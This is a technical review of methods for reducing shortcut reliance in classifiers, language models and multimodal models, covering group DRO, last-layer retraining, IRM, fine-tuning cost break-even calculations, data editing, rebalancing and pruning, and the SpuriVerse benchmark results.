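The method works when the network has learned the right features but gives them too little weight. A bird classifier trained on data in which 95% of backgrounds matched the bird scored 73.8% in its worst group. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same classifier scored 93.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues compare the methods in terms of worst-group accuracy and average accuracy:

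| Task | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| Hair colour | 46.9 / 95.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| Toxic comments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

Last-layer retraining comes within three points of group DRO on every task and takes a tiny fraction of the work. All three repairs lower average accuracy on every task. The toxic-comment row is weak evidence for any of them, because Liu and colleagues note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments without group information does about as well as group DRO.

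Retraining the last layer only reweights existing features, so it cannot add information they lack. When Kirichenko and colleagues paired photographs of cars and trucks with handwritten digits that predicted the label perfectly, a new last layer could not distinguish cars from trucks well. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet classifier also reduced its reliance on texture only partly. On images where shape and texture conflict, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when the whole network was trained on images without natural texture. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that the retrained models could still rely on spurious correlations.

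*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) needs neither group labels nor a named cue. It needs training data from several *environments*, such as different countries or hospitals, in which the strength of the spurious correlation varies. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of cows that stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The method looks for features *Φ* for which a single final layer *w* is the best possible in every environment at once. Because that is hard to compute, the practical version minimises

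Σ *R*_e(*Φ*) + λ ‖∇_w *R*_e(*w* · *Φ*)‖², with the gradient taken at *w* = 1,

summed over environments *e*, where *R*_e is the average loss in environment *e* and *Φ* now stands for the whole predictor. The number *w* only scales the model's output up or down. A model that relies on grass will be too confident in the first country and not confident enough in the second, so rescaling would lower the loss in both, and the penalty is positive.

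*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that the method is fragile. In the paper's linear model, the ideal objective finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than dimensions along which the unreliable features vary. With fewer environments, some predictor that uses only unreliable features has a lower training loss than the best invariant one. In the non-linear case, a predictor can nearly satisfy the practical objective and still behave like an ordinarily trained model on data that differ enough from the training environments. If the correlation between the unreliable features and the label reverses in those data, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero.

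### What stops them from carrying over to generative models

Groups are easy to define for a classifier because it has a fixed list of answers. An LMM that has to name the weather can write "sunny", "a clear day" or "bright, although she is carrying an umbrella". A grader has to map these replies to a few labels before anyone can compute a group loss. Splitting the replies more finely creates more groups, and the convergence guarantee that Sagawa and colleagues prove for group DRO with convex losses weakens in proportion to the number of groups. Ten times as many groups therefore need at least a hundred times as many steps for the same guarantee. Their experiments used at most 64 groups.

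Just Train Twice has a similar difficulty, because its first stage needs a list of the model's wrong answers. A language model's loss on a reference answer can be high just because the model would have phrased the answer differently. A grader therefore has to read generated answers to make the list, and generating them for the whole training set also takes compute.

The last layer of a language model scores every token in the vocabulary and serves every task, so refitting it on a balanced set of weather questions would probably disturb everything else the model writes. The method still works for classifiers, such as toxicity filters, because a new final layer can sit on top of the frozen network. Project-Probe-Aggregate takes a related approach for contrastive image-text models.

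IRM suits fine-tuning data with recorded sources. Web-scale pretraining text rarely has useful environment labels, and nobody knows how many dimensions its unreliable features vary along, so it is impossible to check whether the text meets Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition.

Most of these methods require repeated training, which is an obstacle to using them. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that group DRO requires several full training runs to find good settings. With Just Train Twice, testing three lengths of first run with three values of λ takes one first run, saved at three points, and nine final runs. That many runs is inconvenient for BERT, but it can use up the whole budget for a model with billions of parameters.

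Developers of large generative models can still balance the fine-tuning data, give rare cases more weight, and choose settings by worst-group accuracy on a small labelled set, because these methods don't depend on a fixed list of answers.

### A break-even calculation

A team could fine-tune a model once, or leave it unchanged, answer every query three times (for instance, on three counterfactual edits of the query), and combine the answers. Which option is cheaper depends on how many queries the model will answer.

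Let *N* be the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *T* the total number of tokens in a query and its answer, and *k* the number of answers per query. Processing one token takes about 2*N* operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition.

Training takes more computation. Ko (2025) breaks this down by layer in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*. Full fine-tuning involves three matrix multiplications of equal size in each layer. The first computes the layer's output. The second computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, which earlier layers need for their own updates. The third computes the gradient with respect to the layer's weights. Together they take about 6*N* operations per token. Training an adapter leaves the original weights frozen, so it skips their gradients and adds only small multiplications for the adapter.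 It still needs the input gradients, because adapters in earlier layers depend on them. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) accordingly counts 4*N* + 6*N*_LoRA operations per token, where *N*_LoRA is the number of parameters in the adapter. At low rank, the last term is well under 1% of the total.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, 10 million training tokens and queries of 500 tokens, the costs are as follows.

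| Item | Formula | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6*ND* | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Adapter | about 4*ND* | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| One answer | 2*NT* | 7 × 10¹² |
| Two extra answers per query | 2*NT*(*k* − 1) | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

The break-even point is the training cost divided by the extra cost per query. Full fine-tuning breaks even after about 30,000 queries and an adapter after about 20,000. A service with 1,000 queries a day reaches both points within a month.

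The break-even point is 3*D*/(*T*(*k* − 1)) queries for full fine-tuning and about 2*D*/(*T*(*k* − 1)) for an adapter, regardless of model size, which cancels out of the division. Longer answers lower it. If the model writes out its reasoning and uses 5,000 tokens per query, full fine-tuning breaks even after about 3,000 queries and an adapter after about 2,000. For an LMM, both *D* and *T* should include image tokens.

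These figures are approximate. They leave out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text, and they assume one pass through the training data and equal processor time for every operation. In practice, a model that writes one token at a time often leaves the processor waiting for memory, so an operation tends to take more processor time during use than in training, which favours training. On the other hand, if the repeated answers all start from an identical prompt, the model needs to read it only once. The most important assumption is that both repairs work equally well. For LMMs, Hosseini and colleagues found that a majority vote over several wordings did not reliably close the group gap.

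### How much an adapter really saves

The saving of one third depends on the adapter learning as fast as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that it does on small and medium-sized datasets, if adapters cover all the weight matrices and the learning rate is about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. Adapters fell behind when the dataset was too large for their capacity, and sometimes when training used large batches. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* found a smaller saving on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Adapters needed more steps to reach the same level, and used 95% as much total compute as full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 85% at rank 64. Those figures come from one run per setting. If they held for the 7-billion-parameter model, the adapter's break-even point would rise from 20,000 queries to between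 25,500 and 28,500.

Some published counts understate the compute needed to train adapters. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) counts the backward pass only for the components that training updates. This omits the gradients that pass through the frozen weights, so the total is roughly 2*N* per token, half the correct figure.

Adapters can slow training even when they reduce the number of operations, because a GPU runs their small multiplications as separate steps after the large ones. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model with sequences of 512 tokens, Ko measured 222 milliseconds per training step (forward and backward passes) with adapters and 177 without. Leaving the lower layers out of training saves time more reliably, because the backward pass can stop early. On a 7-billion-parameter model, training with an adapter took 7 hours 17 minutes. Training selected columns of the weight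 matrices in the top three quarters of the layers took 5 hours 16 minutes and gave almost the same score on a general knowledge test (52.0% against 52.2%). Training only the top half of the layers was faster still but lost most of the benefit.

For many teams, saving memory matters more, because full fine-tuning stores a gradient and running averages for every weight. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a test in which full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 60 gigabytes and fine-tuning with an adapter took about 23, so only the adapter method fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer card. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

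### Costs outside the calculation

Generating the training data can take more compute than training on it. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes all 10 million tokens of edited examples, that takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than three times the compute for full fine-tuning. This raises the break-even point to about 130,000 queries for full fine-tuning and 120,000 for an adapter, so the choice between the two hardly matters. Checking the edits with a second model and discarding those that fail requires even more compute.

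Repairs at the time of use can also need an editor to write variants of each query. If a 7-billion-parameter model has to write two 500-token variants, the extra cost per query at least doubles, which cuts the original break-even figures by at least half.

Hyperparameter tuning multiplies the training cost by the number of runs, so ten runs raise the break-even point for full fine-tuning from 30,000 queries to 300,000. Adapters may need more runs than full fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that they are more sensitive to hyperparameters, especially the learning rate.

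Evaluation takes little compute. Answering 1,000 test questions of 500 tokens each takes 7 × 10¹⁵ operations, under 2% of one full fine-tuning run. The main expense is writing enough questions for each group. These figures leave out lost accuracy on ordinary inputs, which may matter more to users than the compute bill.

### Choosing a family of repair

Users who have only an interface to the model can change the prompt, change the query or switch to another model. If the cue is known and easy to edit, counterfactual averaging is worth testing, and below the break-even point it is likely to be cheaper than training. If the cue is unknown, users can't tell what to edit, so the money is better spent on finding the cue or running the same paired test on other models.

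If the team has the weights and knows the cue, the first repair to try depends on the form of the answer. For a fixed set of labels, it is last-layer retraining, which takes minutes and soon shows whether the features are good enough. For free text, the team should estimate how many queries the model will serve before it is replaced. If that number is well above 2*D*/(*T*(*k* − 1)), adjusted for data and tuning, the default is an adapter trained on edited examples. Full fine-tuning makes sense mainly when the dataset is too large for an adapter. If the number is below the threshold, correction at the time of use is cheaper.

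When the weights are available but the cue is unknown, a search for the cue should usually come before any training. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, observe that repairs often depend on addressing a specific weakness and are hard to generalise, so a method chosen without knowing the cue may well fix the wrong weakness. If the search finds nothing, it is still possible to give more weight to the examples the model gets wrong, to edit the weight update or, when the data come from many sources, to use IRM. However, there is no sound way to choose the settings without a test set in which the cue misleads. Just Train Twice scored only 40.6% on hair colour when it was tuned without one.

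## Changing the text data

A shortcut starts as a pattern in the training data, so one can try to remove the pattern before training. There are four ways to do this with text: add edited copies of the examples, balance the groups, drop or downweight the examples that teach the shortcut, or remove the cue from the text. These methods differ in how much one must know about the cue and how much data is left.

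### A thousand reviews

For example, a dataset might contain 500 positive and 500 negative film reviews. If the word "cinematography" appears in 500 of these reviews and 475 of those are positive, the word appears with the positive label 95% of the time.

| | Positive, with word | Positive, without | Negative, with word | Negative, without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 1,000 |
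| Adding 900 edited copies | 475 | 475 | 475 | 475 | 1,900 |
| Editing 450 reviews in place | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Discarding | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

The 900 copies are 450 positive reviews with the word removed and 450 negative reviews with the word added. Editing in place takes half as many edits, but the edited reviews replace the originals. Discarding reviews requires no writing but removes nine in ten of them.

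One could also keep the data as they are and count each of the 50 exceptions 19 times, but half of the total weight would then rest on 50 reviews. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², gives 1,900²/19,000 = 190, so the weighted loss is roughly as noisy as a plain average over 190 reviews. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* also argues on theoretical grounds that, under certain assumptions, counterfactual edits need fewer examples than reweighting. Still, 1,900 reviews that include 900 edited copies carry less information than 1,900 separate ones, because a copy repeats nearly everything in its original.

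### Adding edited copies

An edited copy can weaken the link between cue and answer in two ways. A counterfactual edit changes the cue and keeps the answer. The other kind of edit keeps the cue and rewrites the rest so that the answer changes, for example by turning a positive review that mentions cinematography into a negative one that still mentions it. Researchers often use "counterfactual" for both, but below, a copy of the second kind is called a *contrast example*.

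Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used contrast examples on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs with photo captions as premises. A model that saw only the hypothesis, and so could not do the task properly, still got 61.6% right, where guessing gives 33.3%. To find the cues responsible, Román Jaimes scored every two-word phrase *w* against every label *l* with

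log count(*w*, *l*) × log [*P*(*l* | *w*) / *P*(*l*)].

The first factor favours common phrases and the second favours phrases that predict the label. An older version of the score uses the raw count instead of its logarithm. Its top phrase for contradiction is "in the", which occurs 33,127 times but goes with contradiction only 42% of the time. With the logarithm, the top phrase is "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times, always with contradiction.

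The pipeline then took the 20 highest-scoring phrases and sampled examples that contain them. GPT-5 mini rewrote each premise, changing as few words as possible, so that the same hypothesis got a different label. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it moved the boys' trampoline indoors, which changed the label from entailment to contradiction. The pipeline kept only the rewrites that both judge models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, approved. Each hypothesis now appears once with its original label and once with the new one, so a phrase like "nobody is" goes with contradiction exactly half the time.

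This produced 14,631 rewrites for training. Each took at least one call to write and two to check, so the set took about 44,000 calls, plus those spent on rejected rewrites. No person had to write or label a training example.

Román Jaimes started with ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, already trained on SNLI, and compared two ways of training it further. One used only the rewrites and their originals. The other, *dynamic balanced sampling*, added an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples, randomly redrawn for each of three passes. The three passes covered about 176,000 examples, roughly a tenth of three passes through SNLI, and the learning rate was a fiftieth of the original. The hard test set contains 468 examples with suspicious phrases and a rewrite of each.

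| Training | Ordinary test set | Hard test set | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then rewrites and their originals | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then the same, with dynamic balanced sampling | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The last column matters most, because a model that ignores the premise gives both versions the same answer and can never get both right. Mixing in ordinary examples kept the whole gain in that column and cut the loss on ordinary inputs from 5.3 points to 1.0. It is unclear whether the sample has to change between passes, because the comparison doesn't include a fixed sample of the same size. The gain leveled off as the number of rewrites grew, so a team could generate them in batches and stop when another batch no longer helps.

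The same pipeline wrote both the hard test set and the training rewrites, though, and never with neutral as the target label. It changes entailment to contradiction, contradiction to entailment, and neutral to one or the other. A model that learns to recognise GPT-5 mini's phrasing can therefore rule out neutral, both in training and on the hard test set, so the editing created a new spurious correlation. The lack of neutral rewrites may also explain part of the 5.3-point loss. Only a sixth of the contrast data is neutral, compared with a third of SNLI, so the model may have learned to answer "neutral" too rarely.

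It would help if the writing model also produced neutral rewrites and reworded some premises without changing the label, so that its style no longer predicts the label. A hard test set from another source, such as the one by McCoy and colleagues, would then show how much of the gain carries over.

The phrase score doesn't require knowing the cue in advance but, like token entropy, it misses relations such as word overlap. *CoBA* (2025) describes a broader kind of edit, meant to deal with several cues at once. It breaks a text into triples (subject, relation, object), alters the triples, and has a language model write a new text from them. *CoBA* also reports that examples generated for one model may not work for another, so a team that changes models every few months may have to pay for new edits each time.

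Some cues also change after deployment. *Bot Meets Shortcut* studies detectors of automated social media accounts, whose operators can write whatever they like. Shifting superficial text features that had correlated with the labels reduced the detectors' accuracy by an average of 32% in relative terms. The proposed repair again uses counterfactual edits by a language model, but a fixed set of edits covers only the cues its creators anticipated.

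### Evening out the groups

Rebalancing requires knowing the cue. It involves marking which examples contain the cue, counting the groups, and sampling the same number from each. The sampling takes almost no compute, and for cues in text a program can often do the marking, for instance with the expressions that Ravuru and Srivastava generate.

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) compares small training subsets of equal size. On MNLI, where the cue is negation, worst-group accuracy was 32.5% with a random subset and 62.3% with a group-balanced one, while average accuracy was 69.4% with both. On toxic comments, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 66.6% to 75.0% and average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.2%. Balancing therefore did not lower average accuracy at a fixed size. The loss in accuracy comes from leaving out examples. In the comparison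 by Kirichenko and colleagues, ordinary training on all of MNLI did somewhat better in the worst group and far better on average than training on the small balanced subset.

Sampling rare groups more often avoids discarding data, but the model can then memorise the few exceptions, which may be why equal sampling failed when Sagawa and colleagues tried it on MNLI. A small balanced set is more useful for refitting the final layer, which has far fewer parameters to learn. The 100 balanced reviews might be enough for that, but hardly enough for fine-tuning a whole model.

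Balancing a dataset is harder with several cues at once. Five yes-or-no cues and two labels make 64 groups, and in a dataset of 1,000 reviews many of them would be empty. Editing existing reviews can create examples for the empty groups, which no sampling scheme can do.

### Dropping the examples that teach the shortcut

Some examples with the cue do more harm than others. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through 100 training images of one class, 0.2% of the training set, and tested the network on images of a second class with the same line. When the 100 images were easy for the network, it had learned to ignore the line by the end of training. When they were the hardest, it assigned almost every test image with a line to the first class. Using the line is the quickest way to lower the loss on a hard image, but it helps little on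 an easy one because the loss is already low.

This suggests removing only the hard examples that contain the cue. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to tell men from women in photographs where 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Dropping the hardest tenth of the men with glasses, which they put at 1% of the training set, greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Dropping the easiest 97% of these men did not help. The researchers could also avoid labeling the cue by dropping the hardest few examples of each class, whether or not they contained it.

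Label-free pruning works only when the cue is weak. A strong cue makes most examples that contain it easy, so the hardest examples are mostly those where the cue points to the wrong answer, and these should be kept. For MNLI, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels and dropped the hardest examples only from groups in which the cue pointed to the right answer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%. Both results are within two points of group DRO's, using ordinary training on a smaller dataset.

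Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show why difficulty is such a poor guide when the cue is strong. Let α be the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the cue and of the proper evidence. In a simplified model of a network with two labels, they prove that if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

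then early in training the expected loss is below log 2, the value for a coin toss, on every example where the cue agrees with the label, and above log 2 on every exception. In the review example α is 0.95, so the condition holds once the cue is about 11% stronger than the proper evidence. Any score that rises with the loss then sorts the reviews by the word and says little about how hard they are to judge.

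The toxic-comment results in the coreset study fit this. Keeping only the comments with the highest early errors gave 7.2% worst-group accuracy, and keeping only those with the lowest gave 29.6%, compared with 66.6% for a random subset. Average accuracy with the high-error comments was 11.1%, far worse than guessing, so reliance on the cue must not have been the only problem. Perhaps many of the high-error comments were mislabeled.

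To get around the problem, Fazla and Hashemi train two models to help choose examples for the new dataset. The first gives extra weight to examples with a low loss, which exaggerates its reliance on the cue. The second trains with the first one's predictions already added to its own, so it gains little by learning the cue again. Examples that the first model does poorly on are probably exceptions, so they add these to the dataset first. They then use the second model's losses to choose which of the others to add.

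The researchers kept 10% of the data and needed no group labels. On the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 81.2% to 91.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. Training on a random 10% gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.2%. All four of their datasets consist of images, so it is unknown whether the method works on text. Choosing which 10% to keep requires training two models on the full dataset, so the method saves compute only when a team reuses the smaller dataset.

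The amount to remove thus ranges from 1% of the data to 90%, depending mostly on how strong the cue is and whether one knows which examples contain it. In every case, the examples have to be removed before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tests methods that try to make a trained network forget particular examples, including further training on the remaining data. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the cue about as much afterwards as before. A team that finds a cue after fine-tuning should therefore restart from the model it had before fine-tuning.

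### Downweighting by gradient

In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep every example but reduce the influence of suspicious ones during training. Their method uses each example's gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to lower the loss. The method needs a validation set in which the shortcut does not work, and training examples that contain both reasoning steps and a final answer.

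Two signs mark an example *s* as suspicious. Its gradient may disagree with the average gradient on the validation set, so that learning from it does little for examples without the shortcut. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients, *A*(*s*), measures agreement: 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Or most of the gradient may come from the tokens of the final answer, which suggests that the model is learning what to answer without learning how to get there. *R*(*s*) is the answer tokens' share of the total gradient size. With the paper's settings, the score and the resulting weight are

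*S*(*s*) = max(0, 0.3 − *A*(*s*)) + max(0, *R*(*s*) − 0.5),

*w*(*s*) = exp(−3*S*(*s*)).

An example with *A* = 0.4 and *R* = 0.3 scores zero and keeps its full weight. One with *A* = −0.1 and *R* = 0.8 scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and its weight drops to 0.12.

The method then alters the gradients, a step known as *gradient surgery*. If *A* is below 0.3, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient. If *R* is above 0.5, it halves the part that comes from the answer tokens. The first rule makes sense when *A* is negative, because the removed part would have made the model worse on the validation set, but when *A* is between 0 and 0.3, that part would have improved it.

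Cao and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic tasks with 2,000 training examples each. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5. On test examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, average accuracy over the three tasks rose from 19.4% with ordinary training to 87.9%. Reweighting alone reached 40.1% and surgery alone 40.5%, so most of the gain required using both. On the other test examples, average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 92.5%. Training took about 2.5 times as long.

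These gains are large, but there are reasons for caution. The model had 3.2 million parameters, about 1/2,000 the size of a 7-billion-parameter model. With the values chosen in the paper's search over 80 settings, it scored 74.2% on misleading examples, well below the headline 87.9%. The training labels followed the shortcut in 70% of cases and the true rule in the rest. If that includes cases where the two disagree, many labels were wrong, and the method may have succeeded partly by spotting them.

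The most important requirement is the validation set, which held 500 examples that all followed the true rule, a quarter as many as the training set. Anyone with such a set could simply fine-tune on it, but none of the eleven methods compared did that. The separate gradients are another obstacle for a large model, since each has one number per trainable weight. Computing them only for an adapter would make them much smaller, but Cao and colleagues did not test this.

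### Cleaning the cue out of the text

The last option is to remove the cue from the training data. If the cue is a known word, a program can delete it using very little compute. In the review example, this means cutting "cinematography" from 500 reviews. But words that tend to appear with it, such as "camera" or "lighting", would remain and may have the same correlation.

An unknown cue may be detectable if it correlates strongly enough with the label. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues) found that the trigger words attackers plant correlate very highly with their target labels, and used this to defend against the attacks. Natural cues such as "never" in MNLI are harder to spot this way because they correlate much more weakly with the label.

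A language model can paraphrase every training text in the hope of keeping the meaning while removing irrelevant details, including cues that nobody has identified. This requires generating one new copy of the dataset. To test the method, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, planted a token in short film reviews so that it predicted the label perfectly, had other models paraphrase the reviews, and fine-tuned a small classifier on the paraphrases. They then added the token to clean test reviews and counted how often this made the classifier answer wrongly.

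Without paraphrasing, the rate was 50.1%, about what one would expect if the token determined every answer, because roughly half of the reviews would already have the label it pointed to. Paraphrasing cut the rate to 18.8%. The real improvement may be larger, since the same kind of classifier got about a fifth of reviews wrong with no planted token.

The tokens in that test were colours, country names, dates, exclamation marks and web markup, and between 3% and 21% of them survived the rewriting. Names such as "Tokyo" survived far more often. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 kept "Tokyo" in about 79% of the same kind of reviews and the 70-billion-parameter version kept it in about 75%, so a bigger paraphraser barely helped. A paraphraser is supposed to preserve content, and it treats a name as content. For example, when "Argentina" was planted after "effective but too-tepid biopic", the paraphrase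 described a biographical film about Argentina.

In eight combinations where more than 75% of the planted words survived paraphrasing, adding the words to test reviews produced wrong answers 62.4% to 85.2% of the time. Gemma-7B kept fewer than a quarter of the names, but often because it produced fragments or instructions instead of a paraphrase. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* therefore describes paraphrasing as a partial defence that works against easy cases.

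Paraphrasing can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Mateos Salles and colleagues trained three classifiers on paraphrased reviews with no planted tokens and tested them on the original wording.

| Classifier | Trained on originals | Trained on paraphrases | Trained and tested on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 79.7% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| DialoGPT-medium | 78.7% | 59.4% | 78.6% |
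| Arctic-embed-l | 86.0% | 86.3% | 85.5% |

DialoGPT lost 19 points on the original wording and regained them when the test reviews were also paraphrased. It had evidently adapted to the paraphraser's style. GPT-5 mini's rewrites carry the same risk in the SNLI pipeline. Arctic-embed-l lost nothing, so the loss depends on the model and is hard to predict. Before relying on paraphrased training data, a team should search the paraphrases for names and other suspicious words, and test the trained model on text written by people.

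## Training multimodal models on examples where the shortcut fails

Most methods for reducing shortcut reliance in LMMs keep the cue and train on images, found or generated, in which it points to a wrong answer. They do this because a cue in a photograph is part of the scene, so removing it means painting over part of the picture or generating a new one, whereas a cue in text is often a word that a program can delete.

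If the tempting answer is wrong in every training example, a model can lower its loss by learning to avoid tempting answers, which is another shortcut. All the methods below carry this risk, and some of the experiments are much better than others at showing whether the model learned this shortcut.

### SpuriVerse, a benchmark built from GPT-4o's mistakes

Yang and colleagues started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks. GPT-4o got 11,225 of them wrong. When prompted to examine its errors, it attributed 1,717 to spurious correlations and suggested which features had caused them. Two members of the team reviewed these and kept 194. Generating the 3,880 paired images described earlier cost $310. Of the 194 cases, 124 passed the 30-point filter.

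Each case pairs one question with the original photograph and the ten synthetic images that contain the cue, which makes 1,364 image-question pairs in total. In 37% of the cases, the most prominent thing in the picture distracts the model from what the question is about, such as when a figure is jumping in the centre but the question is about someone sitting in the corner. Another 33% involve objects that usually go together. For example, a model may say that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. Some of the remaining cases are harder to call shortcuts, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, which may just reflect poor visual perception.

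The table gives the accuracy of 15 models, in percent. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Original photographs | Synthetic images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 50.5 | 83.7 |
| o3 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33.1 | 45.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.1 | 43.3 | 78.9 |
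| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7 | 41.2 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.8 | 40.2 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 31.5 | 36.7 | 79.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 28.1 | 35.9 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 25.3 | 29.9 | 73.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 71.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 | 24.0 | 75.6 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

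Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the best score on the original photographs, 35.0%, as the paper's results table clearly shows. The text attributes this score to other models, and to different ones in different places.

Every model scored below chance on the photographs, largely because of how the researchers chose the images. GPT-4o had already failed all of these questions once, and models that make similar mistakes will fail many of them too. The synthetic images are a fairer test, though the 30-point filter also favoured cases that were hard for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. Even on these images, the two strongest models were only ten points above chance and more than 30 points below their accuracy on ordinary questions. All 15 models are from 2025 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence about current ones.

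### What a warning in the prompt achieves

Yang and colleagues tried two prompts on three of the models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the synthetic images by 5 to 8 points, but on the original photographs it clearly helped only GPT-4o. In the other prompt, they warned the model that the image might contain spurious features and told it to describe them and then answer without using them. On the photographs, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9%, Llama-3.2-11B's from 35.5% to 50.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 37.9% to 51.6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than two points.

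The researchers call this improvement moderate, since the best result is just 11 points above guessing. It is a good result for a repair that takes one extra instruction and a longer answer. It also looks better than what Hosseini and colleagues got from their prompts, possibly because the cue misleads in every SpuriVerse case, so the warning is always right. The size of the gain is uncertain. Llama-3.2-11B scored 25.3% on the photographs in the main comparison and 35.5% in this one, before anyone changed the prompt, so details of the set-up can account for about ten points.

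### Fine-tuning on some shortcuts and testing on others

For the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers divided the 124 cases into 70% for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing. They repeated this with five different splits and trained rank-16 adapters in both the vision and language layers.

They compared four training sets: the original photographs, the synthetic images with the cue, ordinary questions, and a mixture of the last two. Each cell below gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then Llama-3.2-11B.

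| Training set | Unseen cases, photographs | Unseen cases, synthetic images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 / 41.6 | 41.9 / 39.2 | 81.2 / 73.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 / 48.8 | 38.2 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 71.2 |
| Original photographs | 45.6 / 59.2 | 45.1 / 60.5 | 81.4 / 66.5 |
| Synthetic images | 78.4 / 80.0 | 75.6 / 79.1 | 67.2 / 56.8 |
| Mixture | 64.8 / 71.2 | 64.6 / 68.9 | 74.5 / 64.7 |

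Training on the synthetic images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen cases, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 14 points for Qwen and almost 17 for Llama. The training took about three hours on one H100 processor and used 12 gigabytes of memory, which is well within a small budget.

The mixture kept about 30 points of improvement for each model, out of 43 for Qwen and 38 for Llama, and roughly halved the loss on ordinary questions. The researchers also varied the share of shortcut cases in the training data from none to all. As the share rose, accuracy improved on misleading images and fell on ordinary questions, so a team can choose the share that gives the trade-off it wants.

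Where that point should be depends on how often the cue misleads in practice. Let *s* be the share of inputs on which it does, *G* the gain on those inputs and *L* the loss on the others. Training raises average accuracy only if

*s* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Qwen's threshold is 24% with the synthetic images and 19% with the mixture, and Llama's is 30% and 23%. GPT-4o answered only 20% of the questions in the original benchmarks incorrectly, and the researchers traced a small fraction of those errors to shortcuts. Fine-tuning would therefore lower average accuracy on similar questions. It is worthwhile where misleading inputs are common or where mistakes on them do far more harm than other mistakes.

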